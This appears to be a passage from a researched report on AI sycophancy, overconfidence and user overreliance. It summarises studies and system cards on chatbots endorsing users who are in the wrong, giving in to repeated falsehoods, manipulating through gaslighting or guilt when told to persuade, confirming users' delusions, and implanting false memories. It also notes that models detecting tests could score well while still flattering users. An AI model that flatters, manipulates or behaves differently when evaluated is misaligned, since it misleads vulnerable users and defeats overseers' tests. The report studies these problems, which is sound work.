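It is still unclear why a kinder style should produce wrong answers about trivia. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth in human writing often goes with softened truths and white lies, so a model that learns one may pick up the other. They also suggest that raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness in earlier preference training, and that fine-tuning strengthens what the model learned from those ratings.

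Results from Yang and colleagues fit the first suggestion. They compared a model's internal activity when it sided with a user and when it didn't, and used the difference as a measure of sycophancy. Adding this pattern of activity made two of their three models much more sycophantic but barely affected the third. They then checked which training texts produced the pattern most strongly. For every model, the top four collections were made up of example replies. The highest-scoring texts tended to be subjective and to contain words such as "glad", "pleased" and "fun", while the lowest-scoring were drier and more factual. The link between cheerful texts and sycophancy is only a correlation, since nobody retrained the models without those texts.

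Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested another possible route to sycophancy, in which an AI model rates the replies. They searched for 20 admirable-sounding values, such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic replies. They then asked Anthropic's Claude Opus, without mentioning sycophancy, to write grading instructions for each value. Some of the instructions still treated agreement as a form of kindness. Those for social harmony, for example, rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

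The researchers trained a small Llama model with each set of instructions, and again with instructions favouring the opposite value. After 1,000 training steps, the models wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time when the instructions favoured the value and 36.9% when they favoured its opposite. The gap was in the same direction for all 20 values and grew steadily, from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps to 2.95 after 1,000.

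An effect of 3 points is small, especially as the researchers had looked for values likely to produce an effect. With 20 values picked at random, the effect went in both directions. The experiment still suggests that the problem may be partly due to how developers describe warmth to the system doing the grading. Instructions that asked for sympathy and a correction in the same reply might avoid it, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model with any.

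## How often it happens in released systems

The training experiments show how a chatbot can learn flattery or false confidence, but not how often the chatbots people use behave this way. To measure that, some researchers send the same prompts to many models and count the bad replies, while others search records of real conversations. Prompt tests have produced rates of around 50%, and searches of real conversations have produced rates below 0.1%. Both figures can be right because the first is a share of replies to test prompts and the second is a share of real conversations.

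### Siding with users who are in the wrong

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models for social sycophancy. Four were proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-4o, and the other seven were from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral and can be downloaded by anyone. Earlier tests had mostly checked whether a model accepts a false statement such as "Nice is the capital of France", so they missed a lot of flattery. For example, if a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies "You did what's right for you", it flatters the user while disagreeing with them.

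The researchers used 3,027 open-ended requests for advice, 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, and 6,560 statements describing something harmful, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. On the forum, people describe a quarrel and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. In all 2,000 cases, the readers had voted against the writer. A language model then sorted the replies, and the researchers calculated each chatbot's endorsement rate:

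replies that endorse the action / (replies that endorse it + replies that explicitly don't).

The study's best-known figure, that models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, comes from the requests for advice. (The results section gives 48%.) Crowdsourced human replies to these requests endorsed the action 39% of the time. The 48% could be a relative increase, which would put the models at about 58%, or percentage points, which would put them at about 87% on average. The published chart suggests percentage points, because it labels each model with its difference from the human rate. Either way, some of the extra approval may be harmless, since many people who ask for advice have a sensible plan.

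The Reddit posts are a better test of unwarranted approval. Models sided with the writer in 51% of cases, against a human baseline of 0%. The baseline is zero because the researchers chose only posts that the forum had condemned. But the forum's verdict is collective, and individual readers often dissent, so a single respondent would presumably have sided with some of the writers. Cheng and colleagues report that the result holds against other baselines, including the judgments of paid online workers.

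When models took a clear position on a harmful statement, they endorsed it 47% of the time on average. A typical model took a clear position on only 1,432 of the 6,560 statements, so a 47% rate would mean it explicitly approved of about one statement in ten. That is still a lot for statements about acts such as forging signatures. Cheng and colleagues also showed in experiments that this kind of approval changes how people see their own conflicts.

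### Giving in to false claims

Models do far better when the user is plainly wrong about a fact. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test of seven models by Jordan Rodriguez of the University of Arizona and colleagues. The researchers wrote 100 false statements, such as "Cheese is green" and "All spiders are venomous to humans", and repeated each one 50 times in a single conversation, so each model gave 5,000 replies. GPT-3.5 affirmed the falsehood in 12.3% of its replies, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 3.1% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 0.08% (four replies). GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-R1 all stayed below 1.5%.

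These averages don't show how answers changed during a conversation. GPT-3.5 affirmed 3 of the 100 statements the first time it was asked and 18 by the fiftieth, so asking only once would have made it look much more reliable. In some conversations, it alternated between accepting and rejecting the same statement.

A gentler test gave much worse results. RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* describes an audit in which researchers asked leading models more than 40,000 questions about 1,000 films and 1,000 novels. Each model first produced true and false statements about a film or book, then tried to verify them in a separate conversation. A user then casually mentioned one of the falsehoods. According to the researchers' account in Stuff (2026), a nudge might begin "For me, I really love the scene where" and then mention a dinosaur or a time machine that isn't in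 the story. Gemini and DeepSeek accepted and repeated such falsehoods nearly half the time. ChatGPT and Grok resisted better, and Claude resisted best.

The facts involved probably explain part of the gap between the two tests. Every model's training data makes clear that cheese is not green, but it may include little about the middle chapters of a minor novel. In the Arizona test, too, obscure statements made up 18% of the prompts and 23.4% of the affirmations. The nudge also presupposes the false scene instead of asserting it, so correcting the user means interrupting a friendly conversation about something they love. The man on warfarin did much the same when he added in passing that a few days of ibuprofen should be fine.

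NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tests chatbots on false claims in the news. In its August 2025 test, about one answer in three was false. NewsGuard gave each chatbot three prompts for each of ten false claims: a neutral one, one that assumed the claim was true, and a malicious one designed to get round the chatbot's safeguards (Euronews, 2025). Most users never write malicious prompts, so one in three is a poor estimate of how often they would see false answers.

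Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that the rate at which chatbots repeated falsehoods had doubled in a year, during which companies had made them decline fewer questions and given them access to the web. A chatbot that declines to answer can't repeat a falsehood. Both changes made the products more useful for some questions, so part of the rise resulted from improvements that users wanted.

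### Confidence in their own answers

These tests counted false replies without measuring how sure the models were of them. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured the confidence of six downloadable models: a smaller and a larger version each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. The models answered multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects. The researchers sorted the possible answers into ten bands by the probability that the model gave them, and calculated

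calibration error = Σ (*n* / *N*) × |accuracy − confidence|.

The sum is over the bands, where *n* is the number of answers in a band and *N* is the total number of answers. If a model assigns 90% confidence to every answer in a band and 60% of them are right, that band has an error of 30 percentage points.

After training on text prediction alone, the six models had calibration errors of 4 to 10 points. The finished chat versions had errors of 11 to 42 points, although they got slightly more questions right. Most of the increase in error came from the later training, and the chat format added a little.

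The researchers then showed each model a question with one of the four possible answers and asked how likely that answer was to be correct. Sometimes the answer appeared in the user's message and sometimes in the model's own previous reply. On average, models rated the same answer 16 to 27 points more likely to be correct when it appeared in their own reply, depending on how the researchers asked. The researchers tested all four options, so wrong answers got higher ratings too. Someone who asks a chatbot to rate the answer it has just given is therefore getting a rating biased in that answer's favor.

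The models trusted the user's answer less than their own, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the evidence of sycophancy, because the user in this experiment only supplied an answer and never objected or argued for it. A model could easily overrate its own answer and still abandon it when somebody complains. The study also covers models that are small by current standards, and its four-option exam questions are very different from a worried message about back pain. Its confidence scores also don't show how certain the wording of an ordinary reply would sound.

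### Manipulation that nobody asked for

A business might tell its chatbot to be persuasive without wanting it to manipulate anyone. For *ChatbotManip*, Contro, Deol and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B to write conversations between a chatbot and a user on topics including shopping, career decisions, referendums and controversial opinions. The chatbot was supposed to use a particular tactic, such as guilt-tripping, in some conversations, and to be persuasive or just helpful in others. Seven paid annotators who had passed a screening test judged the conversations.

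Annotators found manipulation in 84% of the conversations where the AI was told to manipulate, 75% of those where it was told only to persuade, and 10% of those where it was told to be helpful. In the persuasive conversations, the AI used what they called gaslighting in 56%, played on fear in 27% and played on guilt in 26%.

A single ordinary commercial instruction caused the rise from 10% to 75%. A company that gives this instruction can't easily claim that the influence was unintended, but it may well be surprised by the tactics. The percentages are shaky, though. Annotators agreed fairly well on whether a conversation was manipulative but much less on which tactic it used, and by one of the two measures of agreement they did worst on gaslighting, the tactic they reported most. The models also wrote both sides of the conversation, with no real users, so the study partly measures how language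 models portray a persuasive chatbot.

### What companies report about newer models

Cheng, Rodriguez, Sanz-Guerrero, Contro and their colleagues all studied models released in 2025 or earlier. For newer models, the main source is the system card, in which a company describes its tests of a model, usually at release.

The April 2026 news article *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* took several figures from these cards. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected false premises in 77.2% of Anthropic's tests, and Claude Mythos did so in 80%. OpenAI reported that its models at the time gave replies containing incorrect information up to 5.8% of the time when they could browse the web and 10.9% when they couldn't. The two companies' figures aren't comparable, because every question in Anthropic's test has a mistake built into it, which is bound to produce more failures than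 ordinary questions would.

Both companies have since released several newer models and report progress. Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 5 was "markedly improved" on hallucination and sycophancy compared with Sonnet 4.6. It also gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, so the company may have reduced one fault by slightly increasing another. Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September, did about as well as Opus 5 on mental health tests, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) adds that it had the best scores of any model so far on the company's automated audit of behaviour. The audit runs thousands of simulated scenarios and covers many kinds of misconduct, so a good overall score doesn't show how much the model flatters users. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely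 than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests taken from real use.

I think these reports are decent evidence that the problem has shrunk, at least on the kinds of prompt that companies test. They are weaker evidence of how common it is now, because a comparison with last year's model doesn't give a rate. Another difficulty is that models increasingly detect tests. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5's internal activity appears to distinguish tests from real use in most cases, though the company has seen only modest effects on behaviour so far. If those effects grow, a model could score well on sycophancy tests and still flatter its users.

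### A week of conversations with Claude

Records of real use avoid that difficulty. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Mrinank Sharma, who also led the 2023 study of raters' choices, did the analysis at Anthropic, which makes Claude. About 60% of the conversations were with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

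The researchers looked for what they call situational disempowerment, in which a conversation moves someone towards false beliefs, value judgments that aren't really theirs, or actions that conflict with their own values. This is broader than manipulation. For example, someone short of time who asks a chatbot to write a letter for them may send views they don't hold, even though the chatbot didn't pressure them.

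The researchers could rarely tell from one conversation what a person valued or did next, so they mostly measured the potential for each kind of distortion. An AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant conversations, and the larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also looked for signs that a distortion had happened, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief.

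| Kind of distortion | What counts as severe | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The chatbot confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgment | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the chatbot | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Action | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

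About one conversation in 1,300 had the potential for severe reality distortion, the most common of the severe kinds. In the moderate and severe cases, the most common cause was Claude validating what the user already believed, followed by false precision, where it gave exact answers to questions that nobody could answer exactly. Outright fabrication was rare. Agreement and false confidence therefore seem to matter more here than hallucination, though a grader may also find flattery easier to spot than an invented fact.

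The beliefs most often concerned what other people were thinking or feeling. In one group of severe conversations, users suspected that somebody was persecuting them, and Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, with replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In most conversations that distorted reality, the distortion grew over time, as the mathematical models of delusional spirals predict.

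Distortions of value judgment and action more often stayed at the same level. Some users asked whether they or their partners were in the wrong, and Claude called the partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side. Others asked for romantic messages, and Claude wrote complete scripts, sometimes with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. A few came back upset and said things like "it wasn't me". Most users who had come to believe something false continued to believe it.

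### Where the cases are concentrated

The rate varies widely by topic. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. In software development, which made up about 40% of all use, it appeared in less than 1%. Someone who talks to Claude about a failing marriage is therefore likely to encounter the problem far more often than someone who uses it only to write code.

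It was also more common among users who seemed vulnerable, attached to the chatbot or dependent on it, or who treated it as an authority. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. The pattern doesn't establish that vulnerability makes people easier to mislead, because people in a crisis also bring up more of the subjects on which a chatbot can do harm.

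All these figures depend on an AI grader. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but that standard is generous on a four-level scale, because a rating of "severe" passes even if a person would choose "moderate". Small errors also matter a lot when cases are rare. If the grader wrongly marked one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise. They regard the figures in the last column as a probable minimum, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so. That is reasonable if the grader didn't also record regret or false belief where there was none.

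### The rise during 2025

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers studied change over time using conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. They sampled more than 500,000 of these from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

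Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the sharp increase to any single cause. It began shortly after Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out, so those models may have contributed, but the share climbed over several months instead of jumping on the day of release. People also began to discuss personal subjects more, which explains only part of the rise, because the rate went up within those subjects too. Signs of vulnerability became more common as well. Users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Better models could also have produced part of the rise. If people used to press thumbs down mainly because Claude had failed at a task, and it now fails less often, personal conversations will make up a larger share of the remaining ratings.

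### Why users approve

Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion more often than to rated conversations in general, and this was true of all three kinds of distortion. Where there were signs that a distortion had actually happened, users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still rated the conversation above average, but those whose judgments or actions seemed to have gone wrong rated it well below. Those low ratings are unsurprising, since regret was one of the signs the grader looked for.

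If Anthropic trained directly on these ratings, it could reward the behaviour, as happened in Williams and colleagues' experiment with simulated therapy users. Companies normally train on a reward model's scores instead, so Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to give high scores to helpful, honest and harmless replies. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write prompts that invited a disempowering reply and kept 360 of the most effective. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each prompt, and the researchers used the reward model to select the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger sets of them. If the reward model gave disempowering replies higher scores, their share among the selected replies would have grown as the sets got larger.

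The share barely changed, so this reward model doesn't seem to make Claude more or less likely to disempower people. However, the grader sometimes gave different verdicts on replies that looked alike, and this noise could have hidden a small effect.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that the users' approval could expose a weakness in training on short-term preferences or reflect "a robust human desire to defer". Deferring isn't always a mistake. People leave decisions to doctors and lawyers, and someone who hates writing difficult messages may be glad to have one written for them, even after thinking it over.

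The second reading fits the value judgments and actions quite well, because most of those users had asked for a verdict or a script. I find it less convincing for false beliefs. People who ask "am I crazy?" presumably want a true answer, and they can't rate the chatbot lower for a false one if they don't know it is false. We can't resolve this from the ratings, because each applies to a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply.

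### From percentages to people

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The company stressed that such conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates might change. At the same time, it added tests for unhealthy emotional dependence and for mental health to the checks it publishes for its models.

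ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users that month. The number who showed signs of emotional attachment is therefore

0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000 people a week.

The same calculation gives 560,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania. Multiplying by 52 would overstate the yearly total, because many of the same people probably appear week after week.

ChatGPT also may not have caused any of this. The World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 300 has schizophrenia, and some of them use chatbots. With 800 million users, OpenAI would find hundreds of thousands of people with signs of psychosis even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone's mind. To measure an effect, researchers would have to know whether these people got worse after they started using ChatGPT, and how they would have fared without it. The number does show how many people in a fragile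 state are reading the chatbot's replies, which is why it matters whether the chatbot agrees with them.

Sharma and colleagues calculated that if a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day and the rate from Claude applies, about 76,000 of them have the potential for severe reality distortion. The number of people involved could be smaller, because one person in a delusional spiral could account for dozens of these conversations.

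The percentage also depends on whether one counts users or messages. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of attachment, but only 0.03% of messages did, because those users mostly write about other things. A company could quote the lower figure to reassure the public, and a critic could quote the higher one, without either being wrong.

### Why tests and records give such different impressions

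A prompt test measures how a chatbot responds in a difficult situation, whereas a rate taken from usage records also depends on how often such situations arise. Suppose that 2% of conversations are about a quarrel in which the user was in the wrong, and that the chatbot takes the user's side in half of them. The rate would be 50% in a test made up of such quarrels and 1% in a search of all conversations. If only one in twenty of the bad replies was extreme enough to count as severe, the rate of severe cases in the search would be 0.05%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the rates from Cheng and colleagues and from Sharma and colleagues needn't conflict.

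The two studies also set different thresholds. A reply that tells someone they were right to skip a friend's wedding counts as a failure in the Reddit test. In the Claude records it might be rated mild or moderate, and the 0.076% figure, which counts only severe cases, would then exclude it. If most of the harm from flattery comes from small encouragements like this one, the rate of severe cases is a poor measure of the total harm.

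Companies also object that prompt tests don't examine the products the public uses. When the British fact-checking charity Full Fact found chatbots repeating misinformation, Google replied that the charity had used outdated models through a channel meant for developers, and that the models on its public website "consistently debunked" the same claims. OpenAI complained that the charity hadn't tested the ordinary ChatGPT. Both companies have an interest in making this objection, but public chatbots do differ from the models tested this way, because they may have extra instructions, web search and a memory of the user. These additions don't always help. In the experiments by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a short profile of the user made models agree inappropriately more often.

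Usage records also have a limitation, which is that the grader often can't tell whether the user was right. Readers had judged the Reddit posts, but when a user tells Claude that her boss is plotting against her, nobody in the conversation knows whether it is true. Records from people who say that a chatbot harmed them, such as the 19 users whom Mehta and colleagues studied, look much worse, but those people are in the sample because something went wrong. And even 1.5 million ordinary conversations contain only what people typed. If the man on warfarin thanks the chatbot, takes the ibuprofen and ends up in hospital, the record won't show that he was harmed.

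## Experiments on confident wording

Experiments can show what conversation records leave out, because researchers know which answers are wrong, can change how confident the answers sound, and can see who accepts them.

### How to measure overreliance

The obvious measure of overreliance is the share of wrong answers that people accept. But someone who rejected everything would get a perfect score, so researchers also count the right answers that people reject:

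overreliance rate = wrong answers accepted / all wrong answers

underreliance rate = right answers rejected / all right answers.

The names vary. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), for example, uses "detrimental adherence" for following wrong advice and "detrimental override" for rejecting right advice.

Suppose two versions of a chatbot each answer the same 100 health questions and get 80 right. One sounds sure every time, and the other begins every answer with "I'm not certain, but". The figures in this example are invented.

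| | Sounds sure | Hedges every answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 14 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Right answers rejected | 8 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Overreliance rate | 70% | 40% |
| Underreliance rate | 10% | 25% |
| Bad decisions in total | 22 | 28 |

Hedging reduces overreliance but leads to more bad decisions overall, because most of the answers it casts doubt on are right. It stops users from accepting 6 wrong answers but leads them to reject 12 right ones, so it is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does more than twice as much damage as rejecting a right one. That is true for the man on warfarin, since a needless call to a pharmacist is much better than a serious bleed.

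Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) found a similar trade-off among doctors in *Adjust for Trust*. The doctors used a simulated AI assistant to diagnose 30 invented patients. After each case, they learned the correct diagnosis and rated their trust in the assistant. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

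Srinivasan and Thomason count only cases in which the person's first answer differed from the assistant's. This captures people who changed their minds but leaves out those who were already wrong and became more confident. The man on warfarin had half decided on ibuprofen before he asked, so he might not be counted.

### Saying "I am sure"

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested stated confidence directly in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). Their 301 participants each saw 40 exam or trivia questions with a language model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now old.

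For 179 of the participants, the researchers had told the model to say that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Each step up in stated certainty clearly raised people's estimates, whichever model had answered. The difficulty of the questions can't explain this result, because different people saw the same question with different wordings. People took confidence as a sign of competence, much as participants did with the invented advisers in Sah and colleagues' experiment.

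The other 122 participants read the models' default explanations. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model's internal probability was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. Participants rated the right one higher only 59% to 60% of the time, when guessing would have achieved 50%. The internal probabilities therefore contained some information about the models' reliability that the explanations didn't convey.

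Participants also overestimated how often the models were right on the exam questions, perhaps partly because of how the questions were chosen. The researchers picked questions from across the range of model confidence, and the models got only about half of the exam questions right. Someone used to a more accurate chatbot could overestimate the models' accuracy on these questions and still be well calibrated in everyday use. The choice of questions doesn't explain why participants were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

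On the exam questions, participants also gave their own answers, which matched the model's 82% of the time. Together with the study's accuracy figures, this implies that they accepted roughly 78% of the model's wrong answers and rejected about 14% of its right ones. Rejecting the model's answer didn't help them on average, because they were right 33% of the time when they chose a different answer, while the model was right 39% of the time on those same questions. It was reasonable for people who knew little about the subject to follow the model, but they were too confident in it, and outside an experiment that could affect whether they check its answers.

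### Hedging in other languages

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) asked whether people respond to such wording the same way in every language. They recruited 45 bilingual people for each of three languages, French, German and Japanese, and gave them 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. Participants saw only the opening of the AI's reply, such as "It is most likely", so the content of the answer couldn't sway them. They then chose either to use the AI's answer or to look it up themselves later.

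The researchers separately measured how often models were wrong when using emphatic phrases such as "It is definitely", and multiplied that rate by how often people relied on such phrases.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on emphatic wording | 66.34% | 54.54% | 61.90% | 78.91% |
| GPT-4o was wrong when emphatic | 11.26% | 15.97% | 15.42% | 14.85% |
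| Product of the two | 7.47% | 8.71% | 9.55% | 11.72% |

For the smallest model, a version of Llama 3.1, the product ranged from 25% in English to 55% in Japanese.

Rathi and colleagues call the product "overreliance risk", which differs from the overreliance rate above. It estimates the share of emphatic replies that would be both wrong and accepted, but nobody in the study actually accepted a wrong answer. It also combines error rates from exam questions with choices about geography. The researchers had to prompt the models to express certainty or doubt, because models rarely do so unasked.

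GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese, where 59% of its expressions of certainty or doubt were weak ones such as "I think". But the bilingual participants also relied on hedged replies more in Japanese than in English, probably because Japanese speakers hedge so routinely that readers take little warning from a hedge. The extra hedging may therefore do little to protect Japanese readers.

Rathi and colleagues also report that people tend to rely on plain statements, such as "The answer is", even more than on emphatic ones. A chatbot can therefore seem reliable just by leaving out any sign of doubt, without claiming to be certain.

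### Length and apparent logic

Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations typically had 115 words and its short ones 34, while some participants saw only a statement of about nine words, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, people gave the right one the higher rating 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with bare statements, which is no real difference. The researchers conclude that people were using length as a shortcut.

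The content of an explanation also matters. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 Americans rated 20 news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, they saw an AI system's verdict and could revise their rating. About half the participants saw only the verdict, and the others also saw a reason for it. About half the verdicts were wrong.

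One false headline said that Planned Parenthood had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The explanation supporting it described a nationwide bus tour with stops in several cities, including Raleigh. Details like these make even a false story easier to picture.

A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a false explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, a little over 40% in each case, so most of the combined effect came from the verdict.

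Bad logic weakened the effect somewhat. When the reason given didn't support the verdict, people believed false headlines 0.35 points less than when it did. For true headlines there was no clear difference. This suggests that people don't accept a verdict just because it comes with a reason. But spotting bad logic offers less protection against an argument whose logic is good and whose facts are false, since readers have to know or check the facts to reject it.

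False explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Danry and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, and suggest that novelty or emotional content might explain the difference. A simpler possibility is that people often started near the truth, which left them less room to move towards it than away from it. Smoother or longer text is an unlikely cause, because the two kinds of explanation didn't differ measurably in word count, reading level or tone.

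People who said they knew a headline's subject well were not protected either, and believed the false headlines slightly more after a false explanation. Scores on a short test of careful reasoning made no clear difference.

An earlier version of the study, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), included a second group who judged trivia, for a total of 1,192 people. One of its printed examples treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and labels an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are orange. The mistake doesn't affect the main results, but it is a reason to be cautious about the trivia.

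### An answer in place of "I don't know"

Merely having an answer that reads easily and arrives at once may also make people too confident. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked participants about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and always let them decline to answer. Some participants could also consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, which nearly always got these questions wrong.

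In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people with it declined 6%. A later experiment with 812 people added a confidence rating from 0 to 100. Some of them also earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining.

| | Declined | Correct | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money | 17% | 28% | 29.6 |
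| AI, no money | 1% | 10% | 75.9 |
| No AI, money | 21% | 33% | 37.7 |
| AI, money | 2% | 17% | 73.5 |

By these averages, someone playing for money would lose about 38 cents over the six questions with the AI and about 8 cents without it. Under these rules, answering is worthwhile only if one is more than 50% sure. People with the AI were 73.5% sure on average, so answering made sense given what they believed, but they overestimated how much they knew.

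People who used the AI scored lower than people who had no help, so it must also have led some of them away from answers they would have got right. Participants playing for money were slightly more careful, consulting the AI an average of 4.93 times out of six, compared with 5.44 when nothing was at stake. In the final experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, and people who weren't playing for money declined 1% of the questions, compared with 35% without the AI.

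Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that fluency lowers how much people feel they need to know before answering. They acknowledge that the results could also come from trust in AI, or from people finding it easier to commit to an answer when they have one ready. Their experiments can't distinguish these explanations, because no participants saw the same wrong answers in hesitant or clumsy wording.

It is also reasonable to trust a tool that is usually right, and participants may have had no reason to expect it to fail on films. Newer models would have misled them less, because GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed on the hardest question but often got the others right.

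Ten cents is a small amount to lose. The doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's study also earned a 10-cent bonus for each correct diagnosis, and their patients were fictional. People might check more carefully when their own health or savings are at risk, although Marcoccia and colleagues cite 2026 experiments by Shaw and Nave in which incentives did not eliminate a similar effect.

### Feedback and the cost of checking

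In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn to distrust a chatbot that keeps getting things wrong. They used GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. In their first experiment, 123 students answered questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with the model. The researchers told the model which answer to defend and to be as persuasive as possible. In the first four conversations, it defended the right answer every time for some students, half the time for others, and never for the rest. After each conversation, the students learned the correct answer.

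In the fifth conversation, the model always argued against the student's original answer. It persuaded 95% of the students for whom it had been right in all four earlier conversations, and 61% of those for whom it had been wrong in all four. The researchers had chosen a question each student felt unsure about, so they estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance.

Across all three groups, average confidence on this last question rose from 21% to 76%, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%. The conversations averaged just over a minute. The model was no more persuasive when it defended a true answer than when it defended a false one, so the students apparently couldn't tell from its arguments whether an answer was true.

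In later experiments, some participants received no feedback, so they never learned the correct answers. According to the researchers' summary of all four experiments, a consistently wrong assistant persuaded people 21% of the time with feedback and 48% without it. A consistently right one persuaded them 67% of the time with feedback and 38% without. People without feedback therefore showed no sign of trusting the better assistant more.

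Outside the laboratory, feedback of this kind is often slow or missing. Jones and colleagues point out that someone who follows financial or dietary advice may wait a long time for the result, which could have many other causes. The man on warfarin could take ibuprofen for three days without bleeding and conclude that the chatbot was right.

The experiment varied whether people learned the truth but not how much effort it took to find out. The closest evidence on effort comes from Sah and colleagues, who found that people bought less feedback, at the price of a lottery ticket, when the adviser sounded confident. Rathi and colleagues let participants choose to look the answer up "later", but this took only a click, so their study probably underestimates how often people would skip a real check.

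The students in the first experiment noticed that the always-wrong model was unreliable. But when asked why, they thought it about equally likely that the model was making mistakes and that somebody had instructed it to mislead them. Even people who notice that a chatbot is wrong may therefore be unable to tell a mistake from deception.

### False memories after a conversation

Confident replies may also change what people remember seeing. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 200 people watched a silent security video of an armed robbery. A control group went straight to a memory test. The other three groups first answered 25 questions, five of which contained a false detail. One question mentioned the place "where the robbers dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot.

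One group answered these questions on a form, and another answered a chatbot that followed a fixed script. The last group answered a chatbot that ran on a language model, which the researchers had told to agree with people's answers and reinforce them. If someone agreed that there had been a car, this chatbot might confirm it, add that the camera had probably filmed the car, and praise the person's attention to detail.

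| False memories, out of five possible | Immediately | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Agreeing chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The 36.4% is a share of the possible errors (an average of 1.82 false memories out of five), though Chan and colleagues sometimes describe it as a share of users. The gap between the agreeing chatbot's users and the control group shrank from about 26 points to 16 over the week, because the control group's memories got worse. The chatbot's users were still more confident in their false memories than the control group was.

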